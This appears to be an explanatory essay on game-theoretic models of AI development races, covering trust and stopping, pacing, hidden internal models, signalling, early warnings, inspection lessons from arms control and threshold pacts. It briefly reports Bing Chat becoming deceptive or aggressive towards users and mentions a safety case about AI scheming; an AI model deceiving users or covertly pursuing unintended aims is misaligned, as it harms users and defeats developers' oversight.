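- **Low trust (p below about 7%).** Every equilibrium is an endless race. A company that stops is too likely to find that its rival never will.
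- **Medium trust (about 7% to 30%).** An immediate joint stop by rational companies is an equilibrium, but so is an endless race. Neither company is willing to stop first, so each stops only if it expects the other to stop at the same time.
- **High trust (above about 30%).** Stopping first is worth the gamble, so an endless race between rational companies is no longer certain in any equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on its probability, which falls quickly as trust rises. It is 19% when p is 50%, and 0.2% when p is 90%.

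These thresholds look low because racing is so much worse than a joint stop in this example. They also describe only what rational companies will do and don't measure how safe the world is. If either company is the type that never stops, disaster is certain in this example. Even when p is 50%, both companies are rational only a quarter of the time.

If companies find out sooner that a rival has stopped, a company that stops first benefits because a rational rival follows sooner. But a company also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, which undermines a joint stop. The table gives a company's payoffs when it thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. "Stop together" and "wait and see" assume that a rational rival stops immediately. "Stop first" assumes that a rational rival races until it learns that the company has stopped. "Race forever" assumes that the rival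 also races forever.

| Average lag | Stop together | Wait and see | Race forever | Stop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.18 | 1.20 |

With a lag of 4, stopping together is better than waiting, so a joint stop is an equilibrium. With a lag of 1, each company would rather wait, so a joint stop is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first is still worse than racing forever, and an endless race is the only equilibrium left. With a lag of 0.5, stopping first becomes better than racing forever. An inspection system that cut the lag from 4 to 1 would therefore make the outcome worse, but one that cut it to 0.5 would help.

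The recovery is limited. A joint stop still fails at a lag of 0.5, so one company has to stop first. The proven upper limit on the chance that two rational companies race forever is 89%, which rules out very little. At this level of trust, both companies are rational less than 1% of the time.

How much this matters in practice depends on how common such levels of trust are. With these numbers, faster news eliminates the joint stop and leaves only racing when p is between about 7% and 12%. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the range would be about 34% to 42%, a level of trust that is easier to imagine between real companies. That range is still narrow, and nobody has measured trust between AI developers precisely enough to say whether they are in it. The finding is a reason to avoid half measures in monitoring when trust is poor, not to avoid monitoring altogether.

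### When companies can change speed

Both the ceiling and the trust results assume that stopping is permanent, but real companies can resume training after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the ceiling no longer applies in that case. Threats to resume could keep a race going past the ceiling, but they could also lead the companies to stop earlier than they otherwise would.

The assumption that danger ends with development matters just as much. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping keeps a company from adding to the risk but does not remove it. Fudenberg and Koh show that the company then stops only when α ≤ λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard and λ′ is how fast it grows with further development. Suppose α is 0.5, r is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.12. A company facing a hazard of 0.1 stops, because 0.12/0.2 is 0.6. A company facing a hazard of 0.5 carries on, because 0.12/0.6 is only 0.2.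 It expects to lose everything soon anyway, so it has less to lose from a little more danger. If the hazard has stopped growing, λ′ is zero and the company carries on however severe the hazard is.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* changes both assumptions. Each company can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety line, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is a hazard only while the more capable company is above the line, so the hazard continues during a pause until the line catches up. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means holding capability to the safety line.

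Fudenberg and Koh first assume that both companies see everything and respond only to current capabilities and the position of the line. Under these assumptions, the model has three regions.

| Hazard above the line | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

If the hazard varies with distance from the line, the relevant figure is the constant hazard that would give an open race from the line the same value as the varying hazard does.

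The boundaries come from comparing the hazard with growth in profit. When two level companies race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, both prefer to race and neither gains from an agreement to pace. The upper boundary is higher because a company that slows down alone gives up more growth in its own profit, (1 − g)α. Above that boundary, a company that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

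With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard above the line, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. If one company is on the line with a lead of 0.1 and its rival always races, the leader's payoff is 0.340 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.345 if it races from the start. Pacing gives the leader a short period of safety, but it loses its lead and the race happens anyway.

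Perfect observation rules out a race past the ceiling in the first model, but it doesn't rule out racing in the second, because slowing down is no longer a commitment and a rival doesn't have to respond with restraint.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the company behind it races to catch up, and only then do both pace. An AI developer with a valuable lead would therefore have to give it up. The leader in the model does so only when its payoff is higher than from racing on, which requires the safety line not to be too far behind. Even two level companies will pause only briefly for the line to catch up, for at most about 0.12 time units at a hazard of 0.9. If the line would take longer, they race on.

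### Hidden internal models

Companies usually develop a system for some time before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between development and release. A rival sees a new system only on release, and the system earns profits and creates danger only from then on. Both companies start by pacing, and each continues unless it sees the other break the pace, in which case it races forever.

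When a company secretly speeds up, its rival learns of the cheating when the first faster model comes out. The rival then speeds up immediately, but its own faster models take another L time units to reach the market. By then the company that cheated has a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

The calculation below uses the same numbers as before, with a hazard of 0.9 and current profit again set to 1.

1. If both companies pace, profit grows at g(α − β) = 0.5. With a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400.
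2. In an open race, profit grows at α − β = 1, but the hazard adds 0.9 to the rate at which future profits lose value. The race is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.345.
3. While the cheat races and its rival's released models still follow the line, the cheat's profit grows at α − βg = 1.5. If the rival never responded, cheating would be worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1.5) = 0.417, which is more than pacing.
4. The rival does respond after L, so cheating is worth 0.417 − (0.417 − 0.345)e^(−2.4L). This equals 0.345 when there is no lag and rises towards 0.417 as the lag grows.
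5. Cheating is exactly as good as pacing when this equals 0.400. That requires e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L is about 0.61.

Pacing can therefore be sustained with a detection lag of up to about 0.61 time units. Pacing is worth 0.400 at every hazard, since there is no danger on the line. At a hazard of 0.7, an open race is worth 0.370 and cheating without a response is worth 0.455. The condition becomes e^(−2.2L) = 0.648, and the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained falls to about 0.20. The next table repeats the calculation for other hazards.

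| Hazard | Open race | Cheating, no response | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

The model measures time in its own units, not in calendar years. With a discount rate of 3, a profit that arrives 0.61 units late loses 84% of its value. A company that discounted future profits at 10% a year would lose as much only after a delay of about 18 years. So 0.61 does not mean seven months, and it does not show that the gap between AI companies' internal and released models is harmless. The result's sensitivity does carry over. Lowering the hazard by less than a quarter cuts the tolerable lag by two thirds.

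Faster safety work has a large effect too. If the safety line rose at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.7 would rise from 0.20 to 0.55. Pacing would then give up less growth, and a cheat would pull ahead more slowly. Safety research could therefore make up for some weakness in inspection, at least in this model.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator based inside the company. Whether rivals would believe such disclosures is a separate question. In the model, disclosure can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing by both companies remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and hazard. If a company expects an equally advanced rival to race, slowing down alone does not reduce the danger.

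Two features of the model affect how far its conclusion can be trusted. First, it assumes that internal systems are harmless until release, so the only problem with secrecy is the head start it gives. If unreleased systems could cause a disaster, the cheat would also face that risk during the hidden period. That might deter some cheating, but it would put the honest company in danger before it knew anything was wrong. Second, the model leaves out the type that never stops, whose presence made faster news harmful in *Racing to Ruin*. An evaluator who reported everything would reveal both secret acceleration and a rival's decision to hold back, and no model has yet combined the two effects.

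### Waiting to learn

Time can also reduce danger by letting the parties learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain technical knowledge by chance as time passes. In each period, a state can deploy a technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait until it knows how to use the technology more safely. A disaster harms both states.

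According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if a state that is behind feels only moderate enmity towards its rival or is not very capable, it waits and uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If its enmity is high and it is nearly as capable as the leader, it takes the risk of deploying early. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, because the state can then compete with fewer safety shortcuts. But in the one-shot models, where a state that was behind could not improve its position by waiting, close races were especially dangerous when all parties could see each other's capabilities.

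Stafford and his co-authors also find that when rivals are holding back their most dangerous versions, safety research that makes those versions somewhat safer can tempt them to deploy. The extra recklessness can cancel or outweigh the improvement. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress always favours pacing. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of progress. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models safety work that raises the level of capability that carries no risk, while Stafford and his co-authors model work that makes a risky deployment less dangerous without making it safe. Much real safety research probably does some of both, so neither result settles whether a particular advance would help.

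### More companies and different beliefs

Fudenberg and Koh analyse two companies with the same profit function, whereas several developers compete at the frontier of AI. They work out the effects of delay and doubt only for two companies, although the backward-induction argument extends to larger groups. In the version with doubt, a single company that never stops makes disaster certain, so each extra company would add to the danger, much as in the earlier five-company example.

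The model also has only two types of company, though companies surely differ by degrees in how much danger they will accept. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model, where the cost of arming varied continuously, a tiny share of aggressive types could lead everyone else to arm. It is an open question whether the medium-trust and high-trust zones would still exist with a continuous range of types.

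Both models assume that the companies know the hazard and agree on it. If they disagree, pacing can fail even when monitoring is perfect. In the numerical example, a company that puts the hazard at 0.4 values an open race at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it will race from the start, however quickly others would notice. It will do so even if its rival puts the hazard at 0.9 and is willing to pace with a lag of 0.6. Evidence about the danger would help this pair more than inspectors would. It would also help more if a company looked like the type that never stops only because it thought the risk was low.

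The companies in these models also care only about profit, so a disaster costs them nothing beyond their future income. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted the harm to society too. In both models, profits change smoothly with each company's lead, and nobody ever wins the race. Aschenbrenner worried that a secret lead of a few months could prove permanent and decisive. Such a prize would make secret acceleration more attractive than it is in the models, so the results fit commercial competition better than a contest for lasting dominance.

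Even if all the numbers were known, the models would often allow more than one outcome. At medium trust, rational companies may all stop immediately or never stop. At a hazard between the two boundaries, they may pace or race, and with hidden development an open race is always possible. The models contain no rule for choosing among these outcomes, but an adviser can use them to work out the hazard below which pacing is impossible, or when a shorter lag would make it possible.

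## Can a party credibly reveal what it knows or intends?

In the models so far, a cautious company often races because it cannot tell whether its rival is cautious too. The simplest remedy is for the rival to say that it is. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because it binds nobody and does not itself change the payoffs. It may fail to persuade because a committed racer could say the same thing and then race. In the earlier worked example, only a committed racer gets more from racing alone (5) than from joint restraint (4).

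Suppose everyone knows that company B is cautious, but company A is equally likely to be cautious or a committed racer. B will restrain itself only if it is at least two-thirds sure that A will too, so B races, A races as well, and each gets a payoff of 2. If A could convince B that it was cautious, B would restrain itself. A cautious A would then get 4, a gain of 2, while a committed racer would get 5, a gain of 3. Both types would therefore claim to be cautious, so B learns nothing from the claim.

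Talk is more useful when trust is already high. If B thought A was 80% likely to be cautious, there would be two equilibria, one in which cautious companies show restraint and one in which both companies race. An announcement could then help the companies settle on restraint, as in Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model.

### Which costs separate the types

In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can credibly reveal private information when a statement would not be believed. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree can show them, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to complete. In general, a signal distinguishes sincere parties from insincere ones only if an insincere party would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being believed, while a sincere party would gain more than it lost.

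In the example, the signal must therefore lower a cautious A's payoff by less than 2 and a racer's by more than 3. The table gives A's payoff if A sends a signal and B believes it. Without a signal, A gets 2.

| Signal | Cost to cautious A | Cost to racer | Cautious A's payoff | Racer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Small donation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Large donation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
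| Sharing unreleased research | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

A donation to safety research costs the cautious company and the racer the same. Both would make the small donation, so B could not tell them apart. Only the racer would make the large one, because it has more to gain from B's restraint. There is no amount that only the cautious company would donate, so the expense of a signal is, by itself, poor evidence that it is sincere.

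Sharing unreleased research does separate the types here, assuming that a racer has built its plans on a secret lead and a cautious company has not. That assumption is the weak point. A racer that shared some of its research but withheld the best would lose much less than 3.5, and B might not notice.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance between states that distrust each other. To show that it is trustworthy, a state can make a concession that leaves it open to some exploitation. The concession must be small enough that a trustworthy state would accept the risk, but large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would not.

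Another political scientist, James Fearon, distinguished signals that impose a loss on a party at once from signals that impose one only if the party later breaks its word. He called the second kind tying hands. Suppose A deposits a bond worth 5 and loses it if an outside auditor reports that A is racing. The auditor catches 70% of companies that race and wrongly accuses 10% of those that don't. If B restrains itself, a committed racer expects 1.5 from racing (5 − 3.5) and 3.5 from restraint (4 − 0.5), so it restrains itself too. B no longer needs to know A's type. But if the auditor caught fewer than 30% of racers, a committed racer would post the bond and race anyway.

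Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model the AGI race and find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to slower, safer development.

### What AI developers' conduct reveals

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers. A beneficence signal is anything observable that a developer can use to show that its technology and methods are likely to benefit society, including press releases, agreements to accept audits, and scores on fairness tests. The paper offers a framework rather than a solved model of competing developers, so its conclusions about cheap and costly signals rest on results from other settings.

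Rosenstock argues that nobody can detect intentions directly, so it is better to look for signals that are hard to fake. Even if the people who wrote a company's ethics principles meant them, the principles may give outsiders no information about what the company will do. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a weak gazelle could not leap as high. Harmless frogs, by contrast, can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. A signal that insincere parties can fake can still be informative if sending it requires a sacrifice that honest parties can bear.

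The harder a signal is to fake, the less it needs to cost to be credible. Suppose A can pay 1 for an outside assessment that a cautious company always passes and a racer passes with probability f, and that B trusts any company that passes. A racer's expected gain from being trusted is 3f, so it takes the assessment only if f is above 1/3. A donation of 1 did not deter racers, but a fee of 1 for the assessment does if f is below 1/3.

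*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) presents an evolutionary model of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players sometimes err and can apologise. According to Rosenstock, cooperation can evolve if apologies are either costly or hard to fake, but only if players also meet often enough and some are willing to accept an apology despite the risk. AI developers who expect one decisive contest may not have enough rounds for this to work.

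Signals can also become unreliable. Once regulators or customers reward a test score, companies have a reason to raise the score without improving what it was supposed to measure. A company can also mislead with true statements by publicising a good result and leaving out a related bad one.

Public warnings by AI companies are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that the companies have warned of extraordinary danger for years while their business has grown enormously. A committed racer could issue the same warnings as a cautious company that felt forced to race. A company would reveal more to its rivals, including whichever one a negotiator approached next, by accepting a limit that would be burdensome for a racer.

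### Warning a rival about the danger

Sometimes a company wants to reveal evidence about the technology rather than about itself. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes two competing AI companies that each have a private early warning system. Each company decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

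The paper finds a "hysteresis trap", in which both companies set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their position in the race. Hysteresis means that the present state depends on what came before. A simple calculation with invented numbers, not the paper's, shows how such a trap can form.

Suppose a disaster caused by a company's own system would cost it 100, and a project that prevents the disaster costs 5. If only one company undertakes the project, it also loses 20 by falling behind, and the other gains 5 by moving ahead. If both put the danger at 10% or more, joint action is an equilibrium, because the expected loss from disaster is at least the cost of the project plus the forgone gain. But inaction by both is also an equilibrium until the danger reaches 25%. Companies that start out inactive can therefore remain so as the danger rises from 2% to 20%. If the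 danger had instead started at 30% and fallen to 20%, both could still be carrying out the project.

A credible warning might get them out of this trap, but the company issuing it may have a motive to exaggerate. In the example, a company gains 5 if it frightens its rival into acting alone. The paper's second finding is that selective disclosure to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence.

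Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real before it hears from A. A safety test gives an alarming result 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. B's estimate after seeing one alarming result depends on how A chose that result.

| What B believes about A's evidence | B's new estimate of the danger |
|---|---|
| A ran one test and would have shown any result | 32% |
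| A ran five independent tests and showed the worst | 11% |
| Either is equally likely | 16% |

At 32%, B would undertake the safety project whatever A did, but at 11% it would have to be about 91% sure that A would act too. The bottom row is the most troubling because even if A ran a single test and reported it honestly, B discounts the warning, since a manipulative company could have shown it the same result.

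Companies may also select evidence to look safer than they are. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became deceptive or aggressive towards users. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Microsoft never published a report on the incident, and developers have become more selective about what they disclose. A rival that knows this has reason to doubt a company's reports of safety as well as its reports of danger.

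*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. This is a problem for a company with a large lead, which is likely to meet new dangers first, when its rivals are least able to check them. Helping rivals to check could also help them catch up. The paper assesses whether companies could gain by manipulating current early warning systems, and provides a simplified way to score warnings. The scoring method is based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

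An outside evaluator could confirm that a test result is genuine, but the parties might still disagree about how serious it is. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no clear way to settle such disputes between AI companies and the evaluators they hire.

Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing, and finds that a limited disaster does little to slow it unless the disaster leads to a change in the payoffs, such as liability for harm or an agreement to share profits. A disaster can even speed up the race if developers think their own chances of a good outcome are better than their rivals'. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, if the loss from falling behind were 80 instead of 20, a company that expected its rival to carry on would not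 act until the danger reached 85%.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

Inspection lets a party prove what it is doing without having to prove what it wants. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that a state can show it isn't arming by giving its rival enough access. They argue that states rarely do this because the same access may expose weaknesses the rival could exploit, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

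In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while another decides whether to offer it a deal or start a costly conflict, which could be a war or an arms race. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Let δ be the weight on the next period's payoffs, S the value that a deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and G the gain from becoming armed rather than being punished. A deal can deter secret arming only if

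δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left-hand side is the most a cheat can expect to lose by forfeiting the deal's benefits, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain from trying. Suppose the states are dividing something worth 1 per period and δ is 0.95, so it is worth 20 in total. Conflict would leave the inspecting state with 12 and the other state with 5, destroying the remaining 3. Becoming armed would raise the other state's payoff to 15, and each attempt to arm lowers its payoff by 0.1 and succeeds 10% of the time. S is then 3, G is 10, and the inspecting state must detect at least 22% of failed attempts. If spies or satellites can detect that many, the states don't need inspections.

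If they do need inspections, the deal must also be safe for the inspected state. The inspecting state's payoff from attacking with its new information, plus the inspected state's payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming, must not exceed the total value available. With these numbers, inspections can raise the inspecting state's payoff from conflict from 12 to about 14.1 before a deal becomes impossible.

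The next table shows the effect of exposing more secrets, assuming that the inspecting state can detect nothing without inspections and that the other state loses whatever the inspecting state gains in a conflict.

| Inspecting state's gain in conflict per 10 percentage points of detection | Detection needed | Highest safe detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | No limit | Yes |
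| 0.4 | 26% | 53% | Yes |
| 1.0 | 35% | 21% | No |

An inspecting state with more to gain from conflict demands a larger share for keeping the peace. This leaves less to reward the other state for complying, so a deal requires better detection of cheating. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections expose nothing useful, some level of imperfect monitoring will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. They show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

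They study whether a deal can work, and assume that the states will make one if it can. But even with good inspections, two AI companies might both race because each expects the other to, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

### Evidence from arms control

Iraq obstructed weapons inspections in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996. It planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it resisted inspections mainly to protect Saddam Hussein's regime. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, but it was a poor signal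 of guilt because a state with other secrets to protect also had reason to refuse inspection.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily follow the construction of a battleship. They could not agree on limits for air and land forces, which would have required inspectors to distinguish military from civilian production. Britain feared inspections would reveal how few weapons it had. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which Vaynman co-wrote, notes that states also hesitate to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology. AI raises both the problem of distinguishing uses and the problem of restricting civilian ones, since the same chips can train a commercial model or a prohibited one.

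The two rounds of negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles are useful to compare because they involved the same parties and weapons. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. In the second, the United States proposed access to one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. The two sides reached a treaty in 1987, but the inspection plan was not the only change between rounds, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985.

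Coe and Vaynman assessed the trade-off in each case from what officials wrote and said, and they already knew how the negotiations had ended. The cases make the theory plausible, but they do not show how often it would predict the outcome in advance. Almost 40% of world arming over two centuries took place in these arms races, but we cannot infer from that share how much of it better inspection methods would have prevented.

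### When inspection still pays

Inspection is most promising when cheating is slow or brings little advantage, and when inspectors can check the limit without seeing other secrets. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which requires inspections of a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which could require inspections of many military bases. Large AI data centres, like these plants, are hard to hide. Checking what a company does inside them is riskier, because an inspector who examines its training methods might help a rival copy them. An AI version of the missile sensor would report only whether a training run had exceeded an agreed size.

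A third party, such as an evaluator based inside an AI company, could also inspect the company and tell its rivals only whether it had complied. Both sides would have to trust the evaluator to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. A rival can destroy that trust by infiltrating the inspection team, as happened in Iraq.

A party can disclose different amounts of detail to different recipients. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general findings from risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. This was partly to prevent misuse, but it could also protect commercial secrets. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks, which would make honesty less risky. However, a rival that sees only a summary has reason to believe it only if it trusts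 the body that checked the details.

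## Agreements that bind only when enough parties join

A company that can prove it has stopped developing still takes a risk by stopping first. It can limit that risk with a conditional commitment, a promise to adopt the measure if specified other parties do. Anthropic came close to this in 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute had instead asked all labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and none did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow. But some labs may have thought the danger too small, so the letter's failure doesn't show that a conditional request would have worked.

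Anthropic's statement doesn't specify how many others would have to stop. An agreement can specify this with a participation threshold, the number of parties that must sign before it becomes binding.

### Five companies with different conditions

Suppose five companies, A to E, would accept a speed limit if at least 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 others did, respectively. A negotiator asks each in turn for an unconditional promise. A refuses because it needs one partner and has none. B refuses for the same reason, as do C, D and E, which need even more partners. All five would refuse in any order, although each would accept the limit if the other four did.

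Now suppose the negotiator offers a pact that binds nobody until all five companies have signed. Each signatory can count on four others, which meets every condition. If one refuses, the pact never takes effect and the others lose nothing by signing.

A pact that binds after two signatures would also work here, in stages. A and B can sign safely, C and D join once there are two members, and E joins once there are four. But the negotiator would have to know that two of the companies need only one partner each. If B needed three, only A could safely sign first and the pact would stall. The five-signature pact succeeds however many partners each company needs, as long as each would join if all the others did, so it is useful when companies hide their conditions.

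Such a pact can attract the committed racer from the earlier worked example, which would cheat on an informal understanding. If the pact takes effect only if every company signs, a racer that refuses can expect a joint race, because the cautious companies will not hold back without the pact. The racer values a joint race at 2 and joint restraint at 4, so it signs. This works only if someone can enforce the pact, because otherwise the racer would sign and then race anyway.

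### What unanimity costs

Some companies may prefer an open race to any pact, perhaps because they think the danger is small. Suppose each of the five companies is willing to sign with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows how often the pact takes effect.

| Chance that each company is willing | All five must sign | Four are enough | Three are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
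| 0.9 | 59% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 74% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 53% | 84% |

If each company has a 0.9 chance of being willing to sign, lowering the threshold from five to four raises the chance of a pact from 59% to 92%, because no single company can veto it. But the signatories may then have to hold back while one rival races. Company E, which needs four partners, would refuse to sign. A lower threshold can therefore make companies less willing to sign. If that chance fell from 0.9 to about 0.73, the four-signature pact would take effect no more often than the five-signature pact does at 0.9.

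The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, would bind only after at least 55 countries had ratified it. These had to include industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The treaty could therefore take effect without the United States, which had produced 36% of those emissions and refused to ratify. But it then needed Russia, because the remaining countries fell short of 55% without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005. Its members still had to cut emissions, while the United States had no such obligation.

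An AI agreement could likewise set its threshold for taking effect by share of computing power instead of number of companies. It would then never bind a group too small to matter, but each of the largest developers could veto it.

### When outsiders share the benefit

The economist Scott Barrett (1994) asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* how many countries would stay in a treaty that no higher authority could enforce. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

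A simplified version with five companies shows the difficulty. A company that restrains itself loses 5, but its restraint benefits each of the five companies, including itself, by 2.

| Companies restrained | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

The five companies do best as a group if they all join. But if one leaves, the other four still gain 3 each by holding back, so they continue, and the one that left gets 8 instead of 5. A group of four loses a member in the same way. A group of three is stable because if one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so the pact would end and the one that left would get 0 instead of 1.

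Larger benefits make this worse. If each restrained company gave everyone 3 instead of 2, two companies would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the stable group would shrink to two. Its members would get 1 each, although a pact of all five would give each company 10. If the benefit were only 1.1, restraint would be worthwhile only if all five joined, and all five would stay, gaining 0.5 each. In Barrett's general result, likewise, a self-enforcing treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would add little to what the countries achieve without it.

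A five-signature threshold deters a company from refusing to sign only if the others cannot easily rewrite the terms. If the threshold stands, a company that refuses gets 0 instead of 5. But once one company has refused, the other four can gain 3 each by dropping the threshold and signing a pact of their own. A company that expects them to do this will refuse, because it would then get 8.

How far this applies to AI depends on how much danger one outsider can create. Barrett's examples are about pollution, where a country that does nothing still benefits from the cleaner air. If a single racing company makes disaster almost as likely as five would, four companies gain little by holding back without the fifth, so their threat to abandon the agreement is believable. If instead each company that slows down reduces the danger, an outsider benefits from the added safety and may also take its rivals'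 customers, which gives it more reason to stay out.

### Why parties understate what a measure is worth to them

Companies that gain a lot from a pact could pay those that lose by joining. To set the payments, someone has to find out how much each company gains or loses, and each has a reason to misstate it.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. The same reasoning applies if company A wants to pay company B to pause. Suppose B's cost of pausing and A's benefit from the pause are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A pause is worthwhile whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, which happens half the time. B gains by exaggerating its cost and A by understating its benefit, so some worthwhile deals fail.

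Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal when one side's cost and the other's benefit are private, both sides are free to walk away, nobody outside contributes money, and the possible costs and benefits overlap. If the cost and benefit are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, even the best procedure produces a deal only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 0.25. Deals therefore happen 28% of the time, although they would be worthwhile 50% of the time. The procedure still achieves 84% of the possible gain because the deals that fail are the least valuable ones.

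Larger groups have more trouble. Suppose five companies are considering a shared inspection body that costs 25, and each privately values it at 10 or 2 with equal probability. The body is worth having if at least two companies value it at 10, since its total value to the five is then at least 26.

1. A company that claims a value of 2 gets the body whenever at least two others claim 10, which is 69% of the time. On average it will pay at most 0.69 × 2, or about 1.4.
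2. A company that claims 10 gets the body 94% of the time. Claiming 10 therefore raises its chance by only 25 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to a company whose value really is 10.
3. If the charge for claiming 10 is more than 2.5 higher on average, such a company will claim 2 instead. It will therefore pay at most about 3.9.
4. The five companies together contribute at most 13.1 on average, but the body costs 20.3 on average, allowing for the times when it isn't worth having.

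George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied groups in which everyone must consent to a project. They proved that if the cost per member stays the same and some members may value the project at less than that, the chance that it goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows, however the cost is divided. This holds even when the total value almost certainly exceeds the cost. In a large group, one member's report of how much it values the project hardly affects the decision, so the member gains almost nothing by reporting honestly.

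For the same reason, a company making a conditional commitment may say it needs four partners when it needs only two, hoping that the others will go ahead without it.

The result depends on its assumptions. If the lower value in the example were 6 instead of 2, each company could pay 5 and nobody would need to reveal anything. Payments among the five companies don't help when values are hidden, because the calculation already allows for them. They are more useful when everyone can see which party is holding out and what it wants, as with Russia and the Kyoto Protocol.

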